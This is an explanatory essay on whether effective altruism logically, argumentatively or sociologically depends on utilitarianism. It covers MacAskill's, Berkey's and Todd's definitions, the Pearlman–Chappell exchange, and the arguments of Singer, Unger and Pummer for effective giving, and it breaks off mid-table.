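# Does Effective Altruism Depend on Utilitarianism, and Is It Dogmatic to Defend Utilitarianism Against Its Critics?

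## What do utilitarianism and effective altruism each say?

Utilitarianism is the theory that an act is right if and only if it produces at least as much total wellbeing as any alternative open to the person acting. Effective altruism is the project of trying to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and acting on the answer. The name also refers to the movement of people who pursue this project. Utilitarianism took shape in England in the late eighteenth century, and the effective altruism movement took shape in Oxford around 2010. Many of the movement's critics treat it as applied utilitarianism, but its leaders usually deny this. The disagreement is hard to judge without knowing which claims make up utilitarianism and which of them effective altruists need to accept.

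### The claims inside classical utilitarianism

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) and Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) gave the theory its classical form. They were reformers as well as philosophers, and according to the New World Encyclopedia early utilitarians wanted a morality that made no appeal to God or religion. Their theory joins five claims:

- *Consequentialism*: the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcome is.
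- *Welfarism*: only the wellbeing of individuals is good in itself. The classical utilitarians were also hedonists, meaning that they took wellbeing to consist of pleasure and the absence of pain.
- *Impartiality*: equal amounts of wellbeing count equally, whoever has them.
- *Aggregation by sum*: to compare two outcomes, one adds up everybody's wellbeing in each.
- *Maximisation*: only the best available act is right.

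*Types of Utilitarianism*, an online textbook chapter by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell and his co-authors, treats the first four as common to every utilitarian theory, and hedonism and maximisation as features of particular versions.

An invented example shows how much difference each claim makes. Mara has £1,000 to give away and four ways to spend it. The numbers are units of happiness.

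| How Mara spends the money | Who gains | Gain per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music lessons for her daughter | 1 child | 20 | 20 |
| An operation for a stranger in constant pain | 1 patient | 40 | 40 |
| Reading glasses for strangers in good health | 50 people | 1 | 50 |
| Preserving a painting in a sealed cave | nobody | 0 | 0 |

Someone who accepts all five claims must tell Mara to buy the glasses. Now take the claims away one at a time.

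Suppose Mara has promised the money to the patient. A consequentialist counts only the effects of breaking the promise, so if the patient's disappointment subtracts 5 units, buying the glasses still does more good, by 45 units to 40. If Mara is not a consequentialist, she can hold that the promise itself binds her and pay for the operation even though the total is lower.

Without welfarism, the painting can have value that doesn't depend on anyone enjoying it. If that value is 60, Mara should save the painting. A smaller change is to keep welfarism but give up hedonism. On desire theories of wellbeing, a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. On objective-list theories, things such as knowledge and friendship improve a life whether or not they bring pleasure. Suppose the patient longs to finish a book but her pain prevents it. If finishing it is worth 15 units to her beyond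 any happiness it brings, the operation is worth 55 units, which is more than the glasses.

Without impartiality, Mara may count her daughter's happiness three times over, which brings the music lessons to 60. Sidgwick ruled this out, writing that from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. Pummer and MacAskill (2019) give an example in their encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism*. Anya has 1 unit of wellbeing, Basilio 10 and Chloe 100. If Anya and Chloe swapped shares, the new outcome would be exactly as good as the old one. Utilitarians apply this impartiality regardless of nationality, sex, species or date of birth.

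Simply adding up benefits is more contentious. Prioritarians give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, and if Mara doubles the patient's gain for that reason, the operation scores 80. Chappell and his co-authors class this as a rival conception of impartiality. Pummer and MacAskill see no conflict with impartiality, since anyone in the patient's condition would get the same extra weight. Their classification seems better, because prioritarians give up simple addition rather than impartiality. Other people think no number of small benefits can outweigh one large one, and they too would choose the operation.

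Pummer and MacAskill show that simple addition can rank curing many headaches above saving lives. If preventing a mild headache is worth 0.01 units and preventing a death 1,000, then curing 200,001 headaches does more good than saving two lives. Many people find that incredible. Yet most also accept that it would be better to save a large enough crowd from losing their legs than to save two people from death, so they object only to adding without limit. *Types of Utilitarianism* gives another example that supports adding: most people think it worse to impose extremely low speed limits on all drivers than to accept some extra road deaths. Classical utilitarians also count people who do not yet exist, so on their view creating happy lives makes the world better, just as improving existing lives does.

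Finally, suppose we drop maximisation. If any act that produces 40 units is good enough, Mara may choose either the operation or the glasses. Chappell and his co-authors test the idea on Sophie, who can save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 at an even greater one. A strict maximiser has to class saving 999 as wrong, along with saving nobody. A satisficing utilitarian, for whom an act is right if it produces enough wellbeing, can class both rescues as right, but this classification leaves out the reason to save the thousandth person. Scalar utilitarians rank acts from better to worse without drawing a sharp line between right and wrong. Chappell and his co-authors report that leading utilitarians now tend to favour this version. It brings them closer to effective altruists, who also rank uses of money and mostly leave open whether anything short of the best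 is wrong.

Mara knew what each choice would do, but nobody does in real life. Utilitarians who want guidance under uncertainty multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives (100 expected lives) is then better than a 50% chance of saving 150 (75 expected lives). Few of them would recommend doing such sums for every choice. They distinguish a criterion of rightness (what makes an act right) from a decision procedure (how people choose what to do). In practice they mostly advise following familiar rules against lying and stealing, because people who calculate case by case make mistakes. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but the golfer need not calculate with them.

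### Constraints, prerogatives and rival theories

Philosophers who reject utilitarianism usually want to add limits or permissions to it. The limits are called *constraints*, and they restrict what may be done to someone even when doing it would produce more good. Suppose Mara's neighbour has left another £1,000 in her care. If she quietly took it, she could pay for the operation as well as the glasses; the neighbour would lose 10 units and the patient would gain 40. Anyone who accepts a constraint against theft will say she must leave the money alone. A utilitarian can agree only if taking it would have other effects that are bad enough, such as the damage to trust if the neighbour finds out.

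A *prerogative* is a permission to do less than the most good. It would let Mara buy the music lessons even if she counts her daughter like anyone else and accepts that the glasses would do more good. Having a prerogative is therefore different from giving up impartiality.

A *pro tanto reason* counts in favour of an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. Mara's promise to the patient may give her a pro tanto reason to pay for the operation, but she should probably break it if the same money would save a hundred lives. *Beneficence* means helping others. Utilitarians in effect make impartial beneficence the whole of morality. Most other moral philosophers accept a duty of beneficence as one part of morality, but disagree about how strong it is and what may override it.

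Three kinds of rival theory come up often in the debate. Deontologists believe in duties and constraints that are not based on producing good outcomes. Contractualists, of whom T. M. Scanlon is the best known, hold that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Virtue ethicists focus on character and judge acts by whether a generous, honest or courageous person would do them.

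### How effective altruism began and what its members do

The movement's main forerunner is "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", a 1972 essay by the Australian utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer compared people in rich countries who ignore distant famine to a passer-by who lets a child drown in a shallow pond. Philosophy students read the essay for decades, but it had little effect outside the classroom. In 2009 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set up Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least 10% of their income, for life, to charities they believe are highly effective. Sixty-four people joined in its first year. In 2011 William MacAskill and Ben Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that do good.

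The two groups wanted to hire staff and needed an umbrella legal body. According to MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, seventeen people voted on 3 December 2011 to name it the "Centre for Effective Altruism". The shortlist of words for the kind of person they had in mind also included "utilitarian" and "consequentialist". The founders meant the Centre to exist mainly on paper, so they did not expect the phrase to catch on.

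Their successors now handle large sums. GiveWell, a research organisation that looks for the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives, raised $616 million and directed $427 million in the year to January 2026, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. Of the money directed, 39% went to preventing and treating malaria. GiveWell's staff expect the year's grants to save about 86,000 lives, and thought their 2026 grants might approach or exceed $1 billion.

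Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a total of over $1 billion for 2025. The funder was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It funds vaccines, housing reform, farm animal welfare and pandemic defences. It also spent $157 million on technical AI safety research, up from $46 million the year before. Its total overlaps with GiveWell's, because $128 million of its money went out through GiveWell's grants. The totals also don't measure the size of the movement, because GiveWell's more than 35,000 donors need not consider themselves effective altruists.

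Counts of committed people are much smaller. The number of people who had taken Giving What We Can's 10% pledge reached 10,000 in August 2025 (*August News*, 2025). *GWWC's 2025 Impact Evaluation* estimates that pledgers and other donors who use the organisation's services record over $80 million in gifts a year. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences, had 2,943 people at its EA Global events in 2025. CEA staff estimate that about 2,700 people had come through its programmes and gone on to do work that the staff regard as a significant contribution.

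Members disagree about where the money should go. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, analysed about 1,850 responses and found AI risks and global health level at the top, with 35% of respondents calling AI risks a top priority and 30% saying the same of global health and poverty. Asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave on average about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to the long-term future, and 24% to animals. More engaged members leaned towards the long-term future, while less engaged members leaned towards people alive now.

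The balance could shift again as AI companies make their staff rich. Many of the founders and employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, have close ties to effective altruism, according to *From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (KQED).

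### Three senses of "depends on"

People who say that effective altruism depends on utilitarianism can mean different things. One is *logical dependence*, which means that an effective altruist who denied utilitarianism would contradict herself. To check whether this is true, we need to know how effective altruists define their project.

Effective altruism has a *justificatory dependence* on utilitarianism if no good argument for it works without utilitarianism as a premise. Pummer and MacAskill think that a much weaker premise is enough, namely that we have reason to benefit others, whoever they are, and more reason to benefit them more, other things being equal. The dependence may also vary by cause. Almost any moral theory could justify buying malaria nets, but putting the far future first may require adding up well-being across future lives, as classical utilitarians do.

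Effective altruism has a *sociological dependence* on utilitarianism if utilitarians founded the movement, make up much of its membership or steer its choices. The 2011 shortlist bears on this kind of dependence because it shows that the founders were thinking about utilitarianism. It is not evidence about whether a deontologist has good reason to join them.

One of these kinds of dependence can hold without the others. Quakers made up most of the committee that launched the British campaign against the slave trade in 1787, and without them the campaign would have started later or gone differently. But people could see that the trade was wrong without accepting any Quaker premise, and abolitionists who rejected Quaker beliefs did not contradict themselves. Effective altruism could likewise owe a great deal to utilitarians without needing their theory, so the three questions need separate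 answers.

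## Does the definition of effective altruism commit anyone to utilitarianism?

How members define effective altruism determines whether it depends logically on utilitarianism. The founders chose the name in 2011 without defining it, and members described their work in various ways over the next few years. MacAskill's 2019 chapter collected five of these descriptions and proposed a more exact definition, which people on both sides of the dispute have worked from since.

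### MacAskill's definition, clause by clause

MacAskill divides effective altruism into an intellectual project and a practical one. The intellectual project is to use evidence and careful reasoning to find out how a given unit of resources can do the most good, where "the good" provisionally means everybody's wellbeing, counted equally. The practical project is to use the findings to try to improve the world.

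MacAskill compares writing his definition of effective altruism to engineering. He wanted it to match what members already did and to be useful to people with many different moral views. Because he designed it to be broad enough for non-utilitarians to accept, its breadth can't prove that members' activities are free of utilitarian assumptions.

The definition is *non-normative*, meaning it contains no claim about what anyone ought to do. MacAskill considered two normative versions. One would have required everyone to make a sacrifice, such as giving at least 10% of their money or time. The other was conditional and would have required anyone trying to do good with some resources to do the most good with them, within moral constraints. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% opposed a required sacrifice and 12.5% wanted one, while 70% preferred a wholly non-normative definition and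 20% a normative one. These percentages would fit a group of forty people, so a small number of leaders may have decided the question.

MacAskill's other reason is that ordinary members disagree about whether effective altruism is an obligation. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 of them, 56.5% described it as a duty or obligation and 37.7% as an opportunity. He wants the definition to include the second group, and he also reports that when Giving What We Can tried both descriptions on potential pledgers, "opportunity" worked much better. The conditional version also raises hard cases. If someone has already given most of her money to effective charities, it is controversial whether she does anything wrong by giving a little to a less effective one that she loves. MacAskill could have claimed only that everyone has *some* reason to do as much good as possible, but he thought that too weak to be interesting.

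The definition is also *maximising*, but only in a limited way. People can do more good by putting in more resources or by using the same resources better, and MacAskill's definition covers only better use. An effective altruist looks for the best use of Mara's £1,000, while a utilitarian also asks whether she should give more, such as £5,000.

MacAskill uses *science-aligned* to mean that effective altruists rely on data, theoretical models and rigorous argument. He does not mean that they trust only randomised trials, since no trial could measure the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries. Non-utilitarians can accept this part of the definition too. A Catholic charity, for example, could use the same evidence to choose between two vaccines.

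The last clause, *tentatively impartial and welfarist*, comes closest to utilitarianism. MacAskill states it precisely: two possible worlds containing the same finite set of people are equally good if the people in one can be paired one-to-one with equally well-off people in the other. So it makes no difference if Anya and Chloe swap shares (impartiality) or if someone destroys the painting in the sealed cave (welfarism).

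But this condition only identifies ties. Brian Berkey's *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism* (2020) compares two distributions of welfare. In the first, A has 20 units and B has 50. In the second, A has 15 and B has 56. The totals are 70 and 71, so a utilitarian must prefer the second. The people in one distribution can't be matched with equally well-off people in the other, so MacAskill's condition doesn't rank the two, and a prioritarian may prefer the first. The condition also leaves open how to compare worlds with different numbers of people, and hence whether creating happy lives is good.

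Leaders were less united about including welfarism and impartiality in the definition, which 52.5% wanted and 25% did not. MacAskill argues for including them because the definition must restrict which views of the good count. Otherwise, a white supremacist who efficiently pursued his own ideal would be an effective altruist. But restricting the definition to total hedonistic utilitarianism would misdescribe a movement whose members disagree about what is good. The word "tentatively" marks welfarism as a working assumption. MacAskill would rewrite the definition if members became convinced that the best way of doing good might involve something other than wellbeing.

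### How much of utilitarianism is left

| Claim | What utilitarians believe | What MacAskill's definition contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Only outcomes make acts right or wrong | No account of right and wrong | Absent |
| Welfarism | Only wellbeing is good in itself | Wellbeing as a working assumption | Weakened |
| Impartiality | Equal wellbeing counts equally | The same, for resources devoted to the project | Shared |
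| Aggregation by sum | The best outcome has the highest total | Some way of ranking outcomes, left open | Weakened |
| Maximisation | Only the best available act is right | The aim of getting the most good from given resources | Weakened |

Consequentialism matters most here, because a person who rejects it can believe in moral constraints. MacAskill's two clauses don't rule out stealing in order to donate, which someone who pursued the project single-mindedly might do. Pummer and MacAskill noticed this problem and added the words "without violating constraints". The addition changes nothing for a utilitarian, who doesn't believe there are any constraints, and a deontologist can read it as covering every constraint she accepts.

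Singer's version is much closer to utilitarianism. Of the five formulations MacAskill collected, it is the only normative one. In a 2015 essay for the *Boston Review*, Singer wrote that even a minimally acceptable life involves using a substantial part of one's spare resources to improve the world, and that "Living a fully ethical life involves doing the most good we can." By that standard, Mara falls short of a fully ethical life whenever she keeps money that would do more good elsewhere.

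Even so, Singer did not equate the good with total wellbeing, or tell readers to do good by any means available. In the essay's opening, which the website beSpacific reposted, he wrote that obeying the usual rules against stealing, cheating, hurting and killing is not enough for people with money to spare. A reader can agree with this and still obey those rules. In an Oxford lecture the same year, *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) said the movement's values "tend to be consequentialist, but not strictly so".

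### Pearlman's argument and Chappell's reply

Savannah Pearlman, then a doctoral student at Indiana University, did not think these differences were enough to separate effective altruism from utilitarianism. Her 2021 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, *Is Effective Altruism Inherently Utilitarian?*, was partly an answer to MacAskill and to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who had argued that the case for effective altruism needs no utilitarian premises. By "inherently" she meant that effective altruism would not exist without the tenets of utilitarianism, which she listed as consequentialism, hedonism and impartiality. She accepted that effective altruists would not kill a healthy person to give his organs to five patients, and that they do not expect people always to sacrifice their own interests. But she thought that effective altruists are still committed to maximising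 welfare, even if they limit what people may do to achieve it.

Pearlman's main evidence is a comparison of charities, some of which do a hundred times as much good as others. *Effective Justice* (Crisp and Pummer 2020) mentions an even larger gap. By one estimate, $40,000 pays either to train one guide dog or to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, in over a thousand people. Pearlman argued that effective altruists would think a donor who chose a charity one hundredth as effective had violated their core principles and, unless the circumstances were unusual, had acted wrongly. If they only wanted people to do good, they would have no complaint, since that charity does some good, so she inferred that their real principle is to do good *most effectively*. She concluded that effective altruism is "inherently Utilitarian in character, even if the views are themselves distinct", and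 that critics may fairly use objections to utilitarianism against it.

The example shows that effective altruists want to do more than just some good, but not that they need utilitarianism to want this. Suppose a deontologist who never lies, steals or breaks a promise has set aside £1,000 to prevent blindness in strangers. She can think that she should prevent a hundred cases rather than one without needing a general theory of right action.

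Pearlman's three tenets also look less secure than she supposed. She called welfarism a repackaged hedonism, but welfarists who hold desire or objective-list theories of wellbeing aren't hedonists. She granted that effective altruists accept firm limits on what they may do for the greater good, so she can't also attribute consequentialism to them. Many non-utilitarians accept the third tenet, impartiality, when they give to charity. One reader commented under her post that cats are like dogs in some ways, but this doesn't justify complaining that the neighbour's cat barks too loudly, because shared features do not guarantee shared faults.

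Richard Yetter Chappell replied on his blog, in a post also called *Is Effective Altruism "Inherently Utilitarian"?* (2021). He separated three features of utilitarianism:

- *No constraints*: people should do whatever maximises the good, no matter whom they harm along the way.
- *Unlimited demands*: leaving aside acts that are wrong in themselves, people should do whatever maximises the good, no matter what it costs them.
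- *Efficient benevolence*: whatever time, effort and money people choose to spend on helping others, they should spend it in the way that does the most good.

Chappell argued that effective altruists need to accept only efficient benevolence, while most objections to utilitarianism concern its other two features. Pearlman's own cases fit this well. Killing for organs concerns constraints and constant self-sacrifice concerns demands, and she agreed that effective altruists reject both. In her remaining case, the donor to a weak charity fails only on efficiency.

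Readers criticized efficient benevolence from both sides. One reader pointed out that an egoist could accept it, since a person who sets aside no resources for others can't use them inefficiently. Chappell answered that effective altruists also tend to claim that people should devote a non-trivial share of their resources to helping others. He added that every plausible moral view includes this claim.

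Another reader found the principle too strong. It seemed to imply that giving money to an orchestra is wrong but spending the same money on a steak dinner is acceptable, because the dinner isn't benevolent and so needn't be efficient. Chappell conceded that he had expressed the idea poorly. He meant that people may support the orchestra with money they would otherwise spend on themselves, but can't count this as a substitute for effective giving.

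The correction resolves the steak example, but Chappell still has to rely on his further claim. If a donor may treat any gift as personal spending, then Pearlman's donor can call giving to the weak charity a hobby and escape criticism for it. An effective altruist can then fault him only by saying that he should also spend something on helping people effectively.

In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) calls a view of this kind *beneficentrism*, which he defines as the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be one of a person's central projects. He also calls it "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". Utilitarians think it covers the whole of fundamental morality, while others can combine it with duties, virtues and prerogatives. Because it is a moral claim, an egoist has to reject it, but an egoist can accept efficient benevolence without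 giving up egoism.

Chappell does not claim that effective altruism is obligatory. Even when every option goes beyond the call of duty, one can be better than another. Someone who picks a worse one has made a kind of mistake, he says, but other people have no standing to blame her for it, except perhaps when the waste is egregious. He adds that poor choices of charity are harder to excuse than small gifts, because giving more requires a sacrifice from the donor and switching charities generally doesn't. This holds for a donor who responded to a good television advertisement, but less clearly for one who loves the opera, because giving up a cherished cause is a sacrifice too, as Berkey points out in discussing a similar proposal by Theron Pummer.

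### Can anyone criticise or recommend a project that makes no claims?

Pummer and MacAskill think that people who equate effective altruism with utilitarianism make a category mistake, because effective altruism is a project and utilitarianism is a theory. A project is neither true nor false, but they accept that normative claims can support or oppose it, as they can any other activity. Someone can think that mapping the sea floor is a waste of money without accusing the mapmakers of a false belief. A critic of effective altruism can likewise argue that nobody can foresee which acts do the most good, or that the search for them does harm.

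Anyone who recommends the project also has to supply a normative premise, so MacAskill's point that the definition is consistent with any moral view doesn't establish much. Stamp collecting is also consistent with any moral view. A deontologist deciding whether to join wants to know whether her own theory gives her a reason to.

Berkey thinks that effective altruists lose too much by retreating to a bare project. He starts from what they actually do, which includes criticising people. They object to heavy spending on luxuries, to donations to rich universities and opera houses, and to choosing a cause because of a personal connection. If nothing in effective altruism bears on how anyone should act, its members cannot make these criticisms as effective altruists. He therefore proposes four core commitments:

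- *Strong interest-based reasons*: the needs and interests of individuals give others strong reasons to act for them.
- *Cosmopolitan impartiality*: everyone's needs and interests matter equally, wherever they live.
- *Evidence-based decision making*: people should gather evidence about what different efforts achieve and choose by it.
- *Unconditional obligations of beneficence*: people who are well off must contribute something, whether or not they already want to.

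Berkey acknowledges that his account is incompatible with MacAskill's. He also argues from the nature of social movements. People who joined the civil rights movement did not regard its values as optional, and he suspects many joined because they had become convinced they were obliged to. He names no minimum contribution, but says a multimillionaire who gives away 0.1% of her income, however carefully, can't plausibly call herself an effective altruist.

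Berkey's account is much more demanding than MacAskill's, but it still isn't utilitarianism. It allows an effective altruist to believe that it is wrong to steal from a wealthy neighbour to help the poor. She may also give priority to the worst off, spend a substantial part of her money on her children, and deny that there is any reason to bring more happy people into existence. Berkey allows less latitude on animals, whose suffering members may count for only modestly less than equal suffering in humans. Non-utilitarians can also believe in a duty to help, so Berkey can include one in the definition without committing effective altruists to utilitarianism.

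It is doubtful whether the duty belongs there, though. Including it would exclude many of the members who described effective altruism as an opportunity in the 2017 survey, and people build movements without agreeing on a duty. One of Chappell's readers gave the example of open-source software, where some contributors think proprietary software is immoral and others simply like the community. A member can also criticise an opera donor without Berkey's fourth commitment, by appealing to her own moral beliefs without attributing them to everyone else in the movement.

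Benjamin Todd's definition falls between MacAskill's and Berkey's. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, presented it in a podcast by Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), *Benjamin Todd on the core of effective altruism*. He treats effective altruism as a project but adds the claim that if you want to contribute to the common good, it is a mistake not to pursue it. He supports this claim with three premises. The first, *spread*, is that actions with similar costs differ greatly in how much good they do. The second, *identifiability*, is that we can find some of the best actions with reasonable effort. The third, *novelty*, is that people who want to do good are not already doing these things. If the best charity were only 5% better than the average one, or if no research could tell them apart, there would be little point in searching. Critics can therefore dispute specific claims, most of which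 are empirical.

Todd's claim is weakest in its condition, that someone wants to contribute to the common good. She may want to contribute something without minding how much, and it is not obvious that she makes any mistake by giving to the first charity she thinks of. Changing the condition to wanting to contribute *as much as possible* makes the claim almost a tautology. A better condition is wanting to do more good rather than less, other things being equal. Whether it is worth searching for a better charity then depends on Todd's three premises, which people can accept without accepting utilitarianism. But Todd still has no argument against people who don't care about the common good at all, and Berkey wants effective altruists to be able to criticise them too.

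### The motte-and-bailey charge

Critics accuse effective altruists of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone acts on a strong claim, retreats to a weak one when challenged, and later goes back to the strong one. They say effective altruists defend the claim that "it is good to do more good" while acting on something like utilitarianism.

Ben Kuhn made a related complaint in *The Slippery Utilitarian*, a blog post about a *Boston Review* forum on effective altruism. Several contributors to the forum had argued that effective altruists neglect large-scale political reform. Singer replied that evidence for a better strategy could not refute effective altruism, because effective altruists would then adopt that strategy. Kuhn thought this evasive. He argued that effective altruists, as a group, reach a rough consensus about what works and can get it wrong, so they should either explain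 why reform is not the better strategy or admit their mistake. Kuhn is right about that, but such a mistake would be about the effects of political reform and would not show that effective altruists are committed to utilitarianism.

In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), Alice Crary is willing to set aside whether an effective altruist must be a consequentialist, and criticises the consequentialist attitudes that have shaped the movement in practice. Her argument is about the movement's sociological dependence on consequentialism, so a definition of effective altruism can't settle it.

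Chappell proposes two tests for whether the charge is fair: whether the accused person would be satisfied if the critic joined them in the motte, and whether they need the bailey to justify what they recommend. He says he would be satisfied if more people accepted beneficentrism and acted on it, although he is happy to defend utilitarianism when that is the topic. He also points out that people can prefer effective charities and still look after their children and do jury duty, so the usual recommendations don't require impartiality in every part of life. In his view, the critics change the subject by attacking utilitarianism when effective altruists have asked for something far more modest.

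The outcome of the first test depends on what we take the motte to be. If it is MacAskill's bare definition, a critic could accept it completely, agree that the project is coherent, and still decline to take part. Few effective altruists would be satisfied with this. Crisp and Pummer note that MacAskill, in his 2015 book *Doing Good Better*, called it "arbitrary" and "unfair" to favour a less effective charity because of a personal connection. So the charge has some force against anyone who morally criticises other people's giving and then, when challenged, answers that effective altruism contains no moral claims. If the motte is Chappell's beneficentrism, the charge is much weaker, because a critic who sincerely accepted it would have to change how she spends her time and money.

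The answer on the second test depends on the recommendation. A donor who buys malaria nets needs only beneficentrism and evidence that the nets work. A donor who puts preventing human extinction first, because of all the happy people who would otherwise never live, also needs the premise that a world with more happy people in it is better. Berkey thinks effective altruists are free to accept or reject this premise. One can accept it without being a utilitarian, but it goes beyond the claim that helping people is important, so donors who rely on it have to defend it separately.

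## Can the argument for giving effectively do without utilitarian premises?

A person who rejects utilitarianism can join effective altruists without contradicting herself, but she still needs a reason to join. Some philosophers argue that people with money to spare must give much of it to strangers in severe need. Others leave open how much anyone must give but argue that donors do wrong if they choose a charity much less effective than another they could have chosen. None of these philosophers states utilitarianism as a premise, so the question is whether any of them relies on it tacitly.

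### Singer's argument

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned nine million people into refugees. His argument has three premises:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
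3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving to relief organisations, without sacrificing anything of comparable importance.

He concluded that they ought to give, and that it is wrong, not merely ungenerous, to spend the money on clothes they don't need.

Singer also offered a moderate version of premise 2, on which we ought to prevent something *very* bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He illustrated it with the child in the pond, whose death would be very bad, while the rescuer's muddy clothes are insignificant. Suppose Mara has £3,000, and a malaria charity could save a child's life with it. If she was going to replace a kitchen that works well, she ought to give the money on either version. If she was going to pay for her daughter's music lessons, she may keep it on the moderate version, provided the lessons matter morally.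 On the strong version she ought to give it, because the lessons don't matter as much as a child's life. The strong version also requires her to keep giving until another pound would cause her family as much suffering as it would relieve elsewhere. Singer thought the strong version was correct, but he offered the moderate one to show that even a premise he considered undeniable would transform how rich people live.

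Hardly anyone denies premise 1, and people can accept it without being welfarists, since they may think that other things are bad too. Premise 3 is a factual claim. If Singer needed utilitarianism anywhere, it would be in premise 2, but he worded that premise to suit other theories. It excuses people from helping when that would mean "doing something that is wrong in itself", so a deontologist need not steal for famine relief. It also requires people only to prevent bad things. Singer allowed that it might be good to make other people as happy as possible, but not wrong to refrain. Applying the premise to the pond doesn't require adding up benefits across people, because one child's life outweighs one passer-by's clothes. Singer also quoted the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever a man has in superabundance belongs by natural right to the poor.

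McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, adds that Singer did not assume that everyone's wellbeing has equal weight. The kitchen example supports this point. Suppose the new kitchen would give Mara 1 unit of wellbeing, survival would give the child 1,000, and Mara counts her own wellbeing a hundred times as heavily as a stranger's. The kitchen then counts for 100 and the child's life for 1,000, so she should still give.

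As her gifts grow, that much partiality would let Mara stop once a further gift harmed her a hundredth as much as it helped others, whereas an impartial giver would continue until the harm equalled the benefit. In a postscript to his paper, Singer rejected the philosopher John Arthur's claim that we may give our own interests extra weight simply because they are ours. He thought that some impartiality is part of what makes a judgment moral. McMahan is therefore right about the moderate version, but the strong version, as Singer understood it, does not allow prerogatives.

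The moderate version leaves people to decide for themselves what is morally significant, and Singer conceded that this makes the duty too easy to avoid. Arthur had pointed out that someone could consider fashionable clothes morally significant without being obviously irrational. Singer replied that most people will admit to spending considerable sums on things that don't matter by their own standards. The moderate version gives those people a duty to help, although how much they must give depends on how honestly they judge their spending.

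### From the pond to the charity

Peter Unger's *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) makes the argument more systematic by comparing pairs of cases. In one case, the driver of a restored vintage car meets a man who will lose his badly wounded leg unless the driver takes him to hospital. The driver leaves him because his blood would ruin the seats, which would cost over $5,000 to repair. In the other, a householder throws away a letter from UNICEF asking for $100, which would save more than thirty children from dying soon.

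Most people condemn the driver and excuse the householder, even though the driver would have had to pay fifty times as much and would have saved only a leg, not thirty lives. Unger's price for a life was far too low, but the comparison holds at more realistic prices. Pummer and MacAskill cite a GiveWell estimate of about $3,500 to prevent one death from malaria. At that price, the householder would still pay less to save a life than the driver would to save a leg.

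Unger examined the differences between such cases one at a time and argued that none could justify opposite verdicts. He thought people judge the cases differently because the wounded man's need is conspicuous, while distant children are so numerous that any gift seems futile. According to McMahan, Unger explicitly said that he was not relying on any particular moral theory. He wanted to show that people's existing values already commit them to giving away most of their money and property.

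Someone could also make the verdicts consistent by excusing the driver. Few people are willing to do that, so Unger's argument rests on a judgment that most of us share rather than on a theory. A deontologist can also reject Unger's later claim that it can be right to take other people's property to prevent serious suffering, and still accept what he says about the householder, who would violate no constraint by posting a cheque.

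Critics reply that giving to charity differs from rescuing a child from a pond in ways that matter morally, most obviously in distance. Singer answered that distance used to matter because people could not judge or deliver help from far away, but relief workers can now direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as a neighbour could. Another difference is that millions of other people could help. If everyone in similar circumstances gave £5, the relief fund would have enough, so it may seem that nobody has to give more than that. Singer pointed out that this follows only if the others do give £5, and they don't.

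Martha Nussbaum raised a related objection to Unger by describing a world in which everyone followed his advice and Oxfam ended up ruling. In a reply that McMahan co-wrote, Unger said that his advice was for individuals in the world as it is, where most affluent people give next to nothing.

A difference that is harder to dismiss is that a passer-by who rescues a child from a pond can usually go home, while a donor who saves a life this month can save another next month, and so on for as long as she has money. If she passed a drowning child every morning, she might reasonably think at some point that she had done enough. Singer's strong principle would require her to continue until she had very little left. A non-utilitarian can say that her past sacrifices count towards a limit, and so avoid the common complaint that utilitarianism demands too much.

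Other critics doubt that charities save lives in the way that rescuers do. Igneski's 2024 review of the philosopher Theron Pummer's book *The Rules of Rescue* cites Larry Temkin and the economist Angus Deaton, who argue that aid can do harm by weakening local democratic institutions. McMahan finds most philosophical criticism of effective altruism weak, but he takes the economists seriously. Aid may allow a dictator to spend domestic revenue on weapons and soldiers instead of public services. Where this happens, premise 3 is false, and a utilitarian has no better reason to donate than anyone else. The objection threatens the case for some charities, but it doesn't show that the case depends on utilitarianism.

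### Can it be wrong to give to the weaker charity?

Pummer (2016), in *Whether and Where to Give*, assumes that people often have a prerogative to keep their money. Many people infer that if it is up to donors whether to give, it is also up to them where to give. Pummer discussed this inference with at least three hundred people, and about half found it plausible. He tests it by imagining one stranger stuck on a railway track and a hundred stuck on another, with a runaway train approaching on each. You can stop either train, but not both, by giving up your arm. Pummer thinks you may refuse, because losing an arm is a very large sacrifice. But if you do give up your arm, it seems wrong to save the one person and let the hundred die.

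He concludes that, other things being equal, it is wrong to do something much worse than an alternative that would require no greater sacrifice from you. Suppose Mara has saved £6,000 towards a flat and can give it either to a charity that would save one life or to one that would save two.

| What Mara does | Cost to her | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the money | £0 | 0 |
| Gives to charity A | £6,000 | 1 |
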